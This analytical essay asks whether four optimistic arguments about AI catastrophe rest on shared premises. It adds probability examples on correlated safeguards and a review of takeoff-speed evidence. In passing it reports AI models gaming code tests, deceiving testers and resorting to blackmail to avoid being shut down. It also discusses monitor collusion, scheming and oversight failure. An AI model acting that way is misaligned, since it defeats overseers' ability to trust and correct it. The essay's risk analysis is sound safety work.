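# Do the optimistic arguments about AI catastrophe rest on the same premises?

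## Four arguments for optimism about AI risk

Some AI researchers and executives think AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Others think this is unlikely, usually for one or more of four reasons: developers will learn from their mistakes; models that learn from human writing will turn out well behaved without any special breakthrough; many AI systems will keep one another in check; and AI will spread through society as slowly as earlier technologies did. It matters a lot whether these reasons are separate or are versions of the same one.

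The dispute centres on language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that together predict what comes next in a text. Developers train one in two main stages. In pretraining, the network makes predictions across a vast amount of text, mostly human writing, and after each one an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation slightly more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grader, such as a human rater, another model or a test that computer code must pass, scores the attempts. The procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely.

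An AI system can earn high grades in ways that nobody wanted. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, recalls in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* that the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 often used tricks to get its code past the tests. This is an example of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines misalignment more broadly, as any behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent, which includes an assistant doing damage because it misread a request. The fear of catastrophe mostly concerns the narrower case, because a system with an unintended aim may have a reason to resist correction.

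Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the full case for that fear in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alignment researcher Max Harms defends the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* and reproduces Peter Wildeford's summary of it. According to that summary, AI will eventually exceed people at everything. Developers train these systems but cannot choose the aims they end up with. Nearly any aim gives a system reason to gather power and remove anyone who might switch it off. Humanity gets only one attempt, because a failure with superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) leaves nobody to learn from it.

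Each of the four optimistic arguments is an objection to a different part of this story, which is largely why they look independent. If developers can learn from mistakes, they get more than one attempt. If AI systems are aligned by default, their aims will be tolerable. If there is a balance of power, a system with bad aims cannot win. If AI diffuses slowly, no system will soon have that much power over anything important.

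### Learning from mistakes

OpenAI presents this argument as a change of mind. The company used to picture artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work), as a sudden moment, and so it treated weak systems with outsized caution. It at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. It now regards the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, and infers that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The practice that follows is iterative deployment: release successive systems, watch how they fail, and correct the next ones. Laid out as an argument:

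1. AI capability grows through a series of systems, each only somewhat beyond the last.
2. What developers learn from one system's failures helps them make the next one safe.
3. The failures along the way are survivable.
4. So by the time a system could cause a catastrophe, its developers will know how to prevent it.

People often leave the third premise unstated, but Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former researcher at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, makes it explicit. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as writing that alignment is easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that new models need too much capital, improve too slowly during training, and improve too gradually from one to the next for any one of them to bring a decisive advantage.

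Harms is right to separate the first two premises, which can look like one. Progress could come in small steps, and alignment work done at one step could still be useless at the next. He is answering the writer Clara Collier, whose review of the book argues that continuous progress, even if fairly fast, gives humanity more than one chance. In a comment on his essay, Collier concedes that she overstated how much the book depends on an explosive feedback loop of self-improvement. She stands by her claim that the book's story makes sense only if the first AGI differs radically from earlier systems.

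Leike's example of the method in use comes from 2025. Several of the early models with heavy reinforcement learning deceived testers at high rates, and most resorted to blackmail in tests to avoid being discontinued. He was nervous enough to write an internal memo. His team then relied on automated auditing, in which one model sets up a scenario (say, an imminent shutdown unless humans come to harm) and tries to get the tested model to misbehave, while a separate model judges the result. By that measure, the model Anthropic released in November was much better aligned than the ones it had released in May, and fairly simple additions to the training data had reduced failures like blackmail to roughly zero. Leike calls the measure very imperfect, and he is reporting on his own company's products. He also doesn't claim line 4. He writes that nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence, and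 he hopes to reach, by small steps, a model that does alignment research as well as people do and that people can trust with it.

### Alignment by default

As late as 2019, according to Transformer, leading researchers were debating whether an AI could ever understand human values. They had in mind systems that learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, as AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. That process has little to do with human morality. Language models, by contrast, have absorbed an enormous amount of what people write about right and wrong before reinforcement learning begins.

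Garriga-Alonso builds on this in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*:

1. Pretraining on human text gives a model a working grasp of what people regard as good and bad.
2. Further training then moves the model towards the good quite easily, and the model tends to stay there.
3. So ordinary training, without a breakthrough, yields acceptably aligned systems.

Garriga-Alonso adds that, for stronger systems, each aligned model can help its developers supervise and align the next. As part of his evidence, he reinterprets experiments that others find alarming. In one, a simulated trading agent under pressure from its managers bought shares on an inside tip. He thinks the agent correctly guessed what its managers wanted, and he cites the finding that strong instructions for or against such behaviour made it happen nearly 100% or nearly 0% of the time. On that reading, the instructions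 were at fault and the model was, if anything, too compliant. He describes himself as only "fairly convinced" of the thesis.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose reach a similar conclusion for partly different reasons. They stress how much control developers have over a neural network, since they can inspect and change every number in it. Steven Byrnes, who disagrees with them, reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%.

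### Balance of power

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that catastrophe does not follow even if alignment fails in some system. He is responding to a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one branch, a single AI system kills almost everyone in 2030 with engineered pathogens. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains nearly unlimited powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, although medicine in the same scenario can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029.

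1. Advances in AI strengthen defenders as well as attackers.
2. No single AI gets so far ahead that the others cannot at least roughly keep up.
3. Against capable defenders an attack may well fail, and that prospect deters an AI from trying.
4. So a misaligned AI, even a very powerful one, probably does not destroy or subjugate humanity.

Buterin illustrates this kind of defence with pandemics. Better air filtering might cut the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to immunity by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to 18. A disease that each patient would have passed to 15 others would then reach fewer than one, and would die out. These figures are rough guesses. Buterin gives the total as "perhaps 10-20x", and at 10x the same disease would still spread. But the defence doesn't have to be perfect for the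 argument to hold, because a good chance that an attack partly fails may be enough to deter it.

The second premise is Buterin's own. Defence is unrealistic, he writes, precisely in the worlds where one actor gets very far ahead.

A version of the argument also applies within a single company, where some models monitor others. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak calls this perhaps the most important good news so far. As of March 2026, he saw no very significant scheming (a model hiding its aims to get past its overseers) or collusion between models, so developers could use models as monitors. This works only as long as the monitors do not hide misbehavior by the models they monitor.

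### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known proponents of the view that AI is a "normal" technology. Electricity and the internet were normal in this sense because, although they changed nearly everything, they did so through a long process in which firms reorganised, legislators wrote rules and people altered their habits. This spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life after its invention is called diffusion.

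1. A technology transforms society when people put it to use, and invention alone does not do that.
2. Organisations, laws and habits limit how fast people can put AI to use, most of all where mistakes are dangerous.
3. So AI will transform society over decades, which gives people time to adapt and to stay in control.

The second premise has some everyday support. Courts and insurers that use software to predict how people will behave still rely mostly on decades-old statistical methods, though far more powerful ones have existed for years. A complex model is harder to check before use, which matters a great deal when an error could put someone in prison. The premises are compatible with fast invention, although people who hold this view generally also reject a sudden leap to superintelligence.

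### Four reasons or one

The four arguments for optimism support it much more strongly if they are independent than if they restate one reason. A reader who doubts one of them can fall back on the other three only if the same doubt doesn't apply to them. A shared premise is an assumption that, if false, would weaken several arguments at once, and it can greatly raise the probability that those arguments fail together.

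The four arguments might share any of three premises. The gradual-progress premise is that capability grows in steps small and slow enough for people to adapt between them. The similarity premise is that dangerous future systems will resemble today's language models in the ways that matter for safety. The early-warning premise is that serious failures will first appear in small, visible and survivable forms, and that people will act on them. There is already some reason to suspect overlap, since smooth progress is among Garriga-Alonso's reasons for thinking that developers can fail without causing a catastrophe, and Buterin's defenders must at least roughly keep pace with the leader.

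Finding that the four arguments share a premise doesn't refute any of them, because the premise may be true. Collier, for example, can point to years of fairly predictable advances as support for gradual progress. But a shared premise does mean that fewer separate things would have to go wrong for the optimism to fail.

"The optimists" are not a single group either, since few people accept all four arguments. OpenAI relies on learning from mistakes but says in the same document that it is cautious about assuming alignment by default. Barak is hopeful about alignment, but he thinks the worst news is that society is not ready for AI and shows no sign of getting ready, which is hard to reconcile with the reassurance others take from slow diffusion. Buterin still wants to slow superintelligence down. Optimists also differ in how optimistic they are. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a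 programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction in January 2026 from 40–50% to 5–8%. Even after that large drop, he was several times more worried than Pope and Belrose.

Two kinds of case therefore need checking for a shared premise. A single person's case consists of the arguments that person holds. Garriga-Alonso holds at least two, and if both need smooth progress, he has less support than two independent arguments would give him, though he may have excellent grounds for expecting smooth progress. A reader assembles a pooled case from many people's arguments, taking iteration from OpenAI, training on human text from Garriga-Alonso, rival powers from Buterin and slow adoption from Narayanan and Kapoor. No one in particular holds the pooled case, and double counting is easiest there because each contributor states the common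 assumption in different words or leaves it out.

The pooled case can also contain conflicting beliefs. Leike writes that recursive self-improvement, AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, has already begun and may leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence. A reader who accepts both his evidence on alignment and this warning has to give less weight to any argument that depends on having decades.

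## How to tell whether arguments share a premise, and what it costs

We can test whether several arguments share a premise by supposing the premise is false and rechecking each argument. An argument collapses if it now gives almost no reason to believe its conclusion, weakens if it gives some reason but clearly less than before, and stands if little changes. The arguments that collapse or weaken share the premise.

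Someone might give three arguments that a town won't flood: electric pumps will clear the water, motorised gates will close off the river, and a high wall protects the houses. If the power goes out during the storm, the pump argument fails. The gate argument weakens, since workers can still close the gates by hand, but more slowly. The wall argument is unaffected. So two of these three seemingly separate arguments share the premise that the power will stay on.

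Critics can easily confuse a premise that an argument needs with one that only strengthens it. For example, an optimist may mention gradual progress, and even welcome it, while making an argument that would hold without it. And even if an optimistic argument fails, its conclusion may still be true, because catastrophe may be avoided for a reason the argument didn't give.

It also matters whether the author or a critic identifies the premise. Buterin says that his own argument requires rivals to keep pace, whereas Collier, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares, overstated how much they rely on explosive self-improvement. A premise that only a critic mentions may still be real, because people rarely list everything they take for granted. But the critic has to show how the argument fails without it, and consider the best repair the author could make.

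A premise can also be false in several ways. If progress isn't gradual, capability might jump within a week, or it might rise steadily but too fast for anyone to keep up. An argument could hold in one case and fail in the other, so the test gives a clear result only if we specify how the premise is false.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Imagine four safeguards, any one of which would prevent a catastrophe, so that a catastrophe occurs only if all four fail. Each fails with probability 0.30. If they fail independently, the probability that all four fail is

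0.30⁴ = 0.0081, or about 0.8%.

Now suppose that all four depend on some premise S, which is true with probability 0.8. Each safeguard fails with probability 0.15 if S is true and 0.90 if S is false, and apart from S the failures have nothing to do with one another. Taken singly, each safeguard is exactly as reliable as before:

0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.30.

But the probability that all four fail together is now

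0.8 × 0.15⁴ + 0.2 × 0.90⁴ ≈ 0.0004 + 0.1312 ≈ 0.132, or 13.2%.

That is about sixteen times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from cases where S is false. Inspecting the safeguards one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each still fails 30% of the time.

| Setup | Each safeguard fails | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent safeguards | 30% | 0.8% |
| All four depend on S, which is 80% likely | 30% | 13.2% |
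| Two depend on S, two are independent | 30% | 1.6% |
| All four depend on S, which is 98% likely | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| All four depend on S, but only weakly | 30% | 1.6% |

The number of safeguards that depend on S greatly affects the risk. If only two do and the others fail independently with probability 0.30, the risk is just double what it would be if all the safeguards were independent.

The risk also depends on how probable S is. At a probability of 0.98, the risk falls from 13.2% to 1.4%, even though all four safeguards still depend on S. It falls because each safeguard now fails only 16.5% of the time. Four independent safeguards with that failure rate would all fail together just 0.07% of the time, so sharing a premise still multiplies the risk about eighteenfold.

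The last row shows why it matters whether a false premise defeats an argument or only weakens it. S is again 80% likely, and each safeguard fails with probability 0.25 if S is true and 0.50 if it is false. All four still share the premise, but the risk is only 1.6%.

Adding more safeguards that depend on S helps little. With the original numbers, ten such safeguards would still all fail together 7% of the time. Adding a single safeguard that fails independently with probability 0.30 would cut the chance of total failure from 13.2% to 3.9%, a larger reduction than adding six more that depend on S.

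The optimistic arguments do not fit this example neatly. Slow diffusion, for instance, mostly gives people time, which may not prevent a catastrophe unless they use it well. The right numbers are also unknown, because forecasting studies have not measured how strongly the relevant beliefs are correlated. The example shows only how large the effect of a shared premise could be.

### Four ways to survive

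A group of philosophers has applied similar arithmetic to AI risk itself. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, a 2025 paper in the journal Philosophy of AI, start from a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then classify the futures in which one of those premises turns out false, and call them survival stories:

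- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some systems do have that goal, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Each story has its own difficulty. Recent progress and investment in AI are evidence against a technical plateau. A ban needs the whole world to agree, even though every party gains by continuing to develop AI. Competition for resources and human attempts to control AI give even indifferent systems a reason for conflict with people. Oversight relies on fallible people and equipment, but has to work almost perfectly for a very long time.

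Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the stories before it have failed. If each story has a 50% chance of success given those earlier failures, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. They conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so, and that an optimist must be very confident that one of the stories will succeed. For example, to keep the risk to 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of success if both plateaus fail.

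Their formula doesn't assume that the stories are independent, because it asks for conditional probabilities. The figure for oversight should be the chance that it works given that alignment has already failed, but it is easy to put in the overall chance, say 50%, instead. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, points out that people will probably oversee powerful AI with the help of other AI, which they can't trust if alignment has failed. If half of the ways oversight could succeed rely on aligned AI, its chance of working after alignment fails drops from 50% to 25%, and the risk of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. His figures depend on splitting probability evenly between possibilities one knows nothing about, a principle he admits is controversial, but his argument that the risk is higher is still convincing.

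Cappelen and colleagues are a little inconsistent about this. In their introduction, they call the challenges to the four stories "structurally independent", but they later grant that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. If AI systems are in strategic conflict with humanity, they are harder both to align and to control.

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, objects instead that the list of stories is incomplete. Humanity might survive among many superhuman systems, even if some were misaligned and beyond human control, because each would stop the others from taking over. This is close to the balance-of-power argument. Leaving out a route to survival makes the risk look too high, so he treats the method's result as an upper bound on the risk.

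Adding an entry for "any other story" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of. Grossi shows that such an entry, at 50%, halves the original risk to about 3.1%, but if it turns out to contain four separate stories at 50% each, the risk falls to 0.4%.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound and are happy to add a fifth story to cover many competing systems. They doubt they have missed much else, and they may be right. But the size of the overestimate also depends on how likely the fifth story is, and they say it is hard to tell whether many competing superintelligences would be safer than one.

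The classification has another limit, which matters more for comparing optimistic arguments. It sorts futures by how humanity survives, but arguments for expecting different futures can rest on the same premise. For example, alignment and oversight are different outcomes, but both might depend on developers having had years of practice with weaker systems. The time scales also differ, since Cappelen and colleagues ask about the next few thousand years, over which small risks add up, while most of the optimists are talking about the coming decades.

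### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, look directly for weaknesses shared by technical methods for making AI safe, rather than by arguments. They start from defence in depth, the engineering practice of using several protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. If ten protections each fail one time in ten, they will all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together.

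Dung and Mai judge each of seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique has a real chance of not providing safety. For example, AI systems might collude, a model might pretend to be aligned from early in its training, or judging a piece of work might be no easier than doing it.

Feedback from human raters, feedback from another AI, and the use of a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model all fit easily into the way companies already train language models. These three techniques share almost all their failure modes. Two others avoid most of the seven failure modes but are costly, so companies are unlikely to adopt them. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and answers questions without pursuing goals. The other is iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into pieces that weaker AIs can learn. Six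 of the seven techniques, all except Scientist AI, may fail if a model draws the wrong general lesson from its alignment training.

Dung and Mai conclude that relying on current methods is risky, and that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances to one that fails less often. The worked example supports that advice, since one independent safeguard helped more than six dependent ones.

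They rightly call their analysis exploratory. Their table indicates that deception and collusion aren't problems for iterated amplification, but their text says that systems trained this way may be prone to both. More importantly, the table records only whether a technique could fail under some condition. Two techniques with the same weakness need not fail on the same occasion, so the table doesn't show how strongly their failures are correlated.

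A reader's comment on *Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor like safety lack*, an article about the paper, raises a deeper worry. Because a reactor isn't trying to melt down, nuclear engineers can ask which failures tend to coincide, but an intelligent adversary can cause failures to coincide that normally wouldn't. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), which argues for many layers of protection, concedes that the independence of those layers may be the strategy's weakest assumption, for much the same reason. It answers that a misaligned AI would not know exactly which defences it faced. That is somewhat reassuring, but less so if developers use the same AI to build or run the defences.

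### Premises broad enough to fit anything

Dung and Mai's table marks four techniques as vulnerable to the failure mode "Extreme or discontinuous AI capability development", but according to their explanations, only two of the four depend on gradual progress. Those two, AI feedback and training by a weaker supervisor, break down if one generation of AI leaps far ahead of the last. Human feedback, and a technique in which two AIs debate in front of a human judge, break down once AI is too capable for people to judge, however gradually it got there.

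So a broad label has made two weaknesses, each affecting two techniques, look like one that affects four. With the invented numbers above, four safeguards all fail 13.2% of the time if they depend on one premise, but 3.2% of the time if two depend on one premise and two on another, unrelated one.

A shared premise adds appreciable risk only if it could well be false. Any set of arguments shares some premise if it is described broadly enough. All four optimistic arguments assume, for example, that the laws of physics won't change next year, which adds no appreciable risk. But informed people doubt the premises of gradual progress, similarity to today's language models and early warning, so each of these could well be false.

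The shared premise must also be more specific than the conclusion. "AI development will not go disastrously wrong" could well be false, and every optimistic argument would fail if it were, but it only restates their conclusion.

The higher the stakes, the less doubtful a premise needs to be to deserve attention. In the example where S was 98% likely, the 2% chance that S was false contributed 1.3 percentage points of risk. That is more than the total risk of 0.8% with four independent safeguards that each fail nearly twice as often as those in the example.

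## What slow takeoff means and how fast AI is moving

Takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches people to AI that far surpasses them. People who expect it to be slow may mean that progress will be smooth, with each system only somewhat more capable than the last; that progress will be slow, with the transition lasting many years; or that the impact will be slow, because even very capable AI will need a long time to change the physical world and the economy. The gradual-progress premise combines smooth progress with slow progress, while the argument from slow diffusion is mainly about impact.

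Smooth progress can be very fast. A quantity that doubles every month can grow without any sudden jumps, and after a year it is 4,096 times as large. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares smooth AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though neighbouring points hardly differ in height. He adds that a smooth takeoff can be further along at any given date than a sudden one. In a smooth takeoff, early AI systems speed up research a little, whereas in a sudden one AI doesn't speed up research until the breakthrough.

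Slow progress can be uneven. AI research might stall for ten years at a time and leap forward whenever someone found a new method. If superintelligence were three such leaps beyond AGI, reaching it would take decades, but after each leap developers would face a system far more capable than any they had practised on.

Impact can be slow even if progress is sudden. Alexander describes a traveller who brings the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even if the Romans understood the plans perfectly, they could still need centuries to build the coal, oil, steel, aluminium, plastics and microchip industries required to start on the aircraft. An AI that became superintelligent in a week might likewise have to wait for factories. Impact could also be sudden after slow progress. Capability might rise gradually for thirty years until AI could run factories that build more factories, and the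 world might then change in a year or two.

### Four ways to measure takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to the research project AI Impacts, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. This scale measures only calendar time, not the smoothness or impact of the takeoff. A three-year takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale, although many later writers would call it slow.

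In *Takeoff speeds*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow faster than it ever has.

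The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how little warning a slow takeoff could give. Suppose AI can do anything people can, so its output adds to theirs, and AI output triples every year. The table holds human output constant at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
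| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and even slight growth in human output would complete the doubling. The first one-year doubling comes only in year 5, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet AI output grows from about 1% of human output to three times human output in those five years, and the economy looks normal in the first year.

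Because Christiano's test depends on output, it also reveals little about an AI that seizes control before anyone has put it to much economic use. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, avoided this problem by measuring which tasks AI could automate, whether or not anyone had automated them. He defined takeoff as the period from when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate 100%.

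Davidson's best guess in 2023 was that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. One of his calculations shows why he expected the last stage to be so short. He supposed that by the time AGI exists, doubling the quality of AI software might take 4 million researcher-years, a hundred times what it took in 2023. But the computers that had trained the AGI could run 100 million copies of it, enough to do that work in weeks if that many copies could usefully work in parallel. He expected use to lag behind capability, and thought that if AI was aligned, it would take about ten years to go from doing 20% of the economy's tasks to doing more than 95%.

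On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, proposes a way to measure AI's impact. She takes the average pace of progress over the past twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace would then happen in each calendar year.

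She suspects many skeptics would answer that each year would bring slightly more than one year of progress, or that AI would only keep progress from falling below its old pace. At a rate of 1.2, four years would bring 4.8 years of progress.

On the view she calls slow, AI still improves AI, but the process can't run without human labor until machines have also taken over the physical work, such as making chips. If the first four years brought 2, 5, 15 and 50 years of progress at the old pace (the figures are invented), the world would gain 72 years of progress and in 2032 would have the technology otherwise expected in 2100.

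On the fast view, AI automates AI research first. Software becomes vastly superhuman over some months while physical technology changes little, and then centuries of progress arrive within months, weeks or days. The first year might bring 2 years' worth of progress and the second 300.

The skeptical and "slow" views therefore differ by 67 years of technological progress after four years. Cotra thinks much of the wider dispute about AI risk is a disagreement about this number.

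### Progress has been fairly smooth

The best-known evidence on the pace of AI is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to how long the tasks take people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. The horizon reached 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

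The most plausible jump came two months later with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The post *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the model's gain on a broad capability index into nearly three doublings of the time horizon, from 12 hours to 87. METR's chart put Mythos at only about 16 hours, but the model had solved so many of the tasks that the chart could hardly have shown a much longer horizon. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was not far off the trend on the research institute Epoch AI's index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote that it was too early to tell, noting that an unusually large and unrepeatable increase in training compute might explain a single strong model.

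Even on the most alarming of these readings, Mythos arrived about six months ahead of the trend. That departure is real, but small compared with the leap from ordinary software to superintelligence that some people have feared. So the record supports smooth progress, with two qualifications.

One is that the public sees larger steps than the developers do, so progress that is smooth inside a company can look abrupt from outside. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The other is that all of these models were made with the same general method. Alexander reports that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, mainly fear that someone will find a different and much better one. Smooth progress within one method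 is weak evidence that a switch to another would also be smooth.

### Progress has not been slow

METR initially estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. For models released since 2024, the post *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

METR's latest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), come from a new task set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would go from finishing week-long tasks to finishing tasks that take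 a person a work year in about twenty months.

Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, indicates a similar pace. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By a common rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the rule comes from models that METR tested.

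These measures have serious limits. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. The 50% success standard is also low, as Marcus objects, and at 80% the horizon for Mythos was 4 hours instead of 16. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the original tasks were so artificial that we can learn almost nothing from the results about replacing human workers. METR had already acknowledged that a computer could score every task, that no task involved working with other agents, and that few penalized mistakes or required careful use of a scarce resource.

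The November update partly addresses this complaint, and the results support it. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so a time horizon measured on checkable tasks probably overstates what AI can do elsewhere.

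Records of real work show the same gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete tasks for the company's researchers on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So these agents still fail slightly more than half the time at an afternoon's work, let alone a week's. Success also varies by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

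Ramez Naam puts the most emphasis on this gap, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that, at 80% success, AI can handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that start from the capability index and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may need only a tenth as long. That explains part of the difference, but Naam finds a gap well beyond tenfold.

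A constant gap would matter less than it seems, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings. At one doubling every four months, real work would trail the tests by less than two years. Naam accepts this arithmetic but argues that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

He may be right about high reliability, but OpenAI's figures look different at lower success rates. Agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. At that modest level of success, the length of task they could handle at least doubled in seven months. The comparison is rough, because researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

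Doubling every seven months is slower than METR's recent trend, but still fast. This evidence makes it much harder to defend the claim that progress is slow in calendar time, even for readers who trust real work more than tests. It doesn't refute the claim, because takeoff starts only when AI matches people. The measurements cover the period before that, and progress could still slow down before or during takeoff.

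### AI is probably speeding up AI research

Whether AI progress will slow down or speed up depends partly on how much AI contributes to its own development. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

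Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI. On that estimate, without AI's help, Anthropic would be progressing at roughly 1.2 times its old pace.

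The exact figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. So Anthropic may have sped up partly by catching up with its rivals. METR also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, as Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the conclusion.

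The cause is also in dispute. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only training compute with confidence. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, and concluded that these might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. That reasoning is plausible, but the redactions make it hard to check.

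Until recently, Anthropic's own statements were evidence against a doubling of its research speed. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research, though less than twofold. An unredacted copy kept inside the company was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In September, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's later figure is higher partly because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz also points out that METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that hope or fear explains their reading of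 the data.

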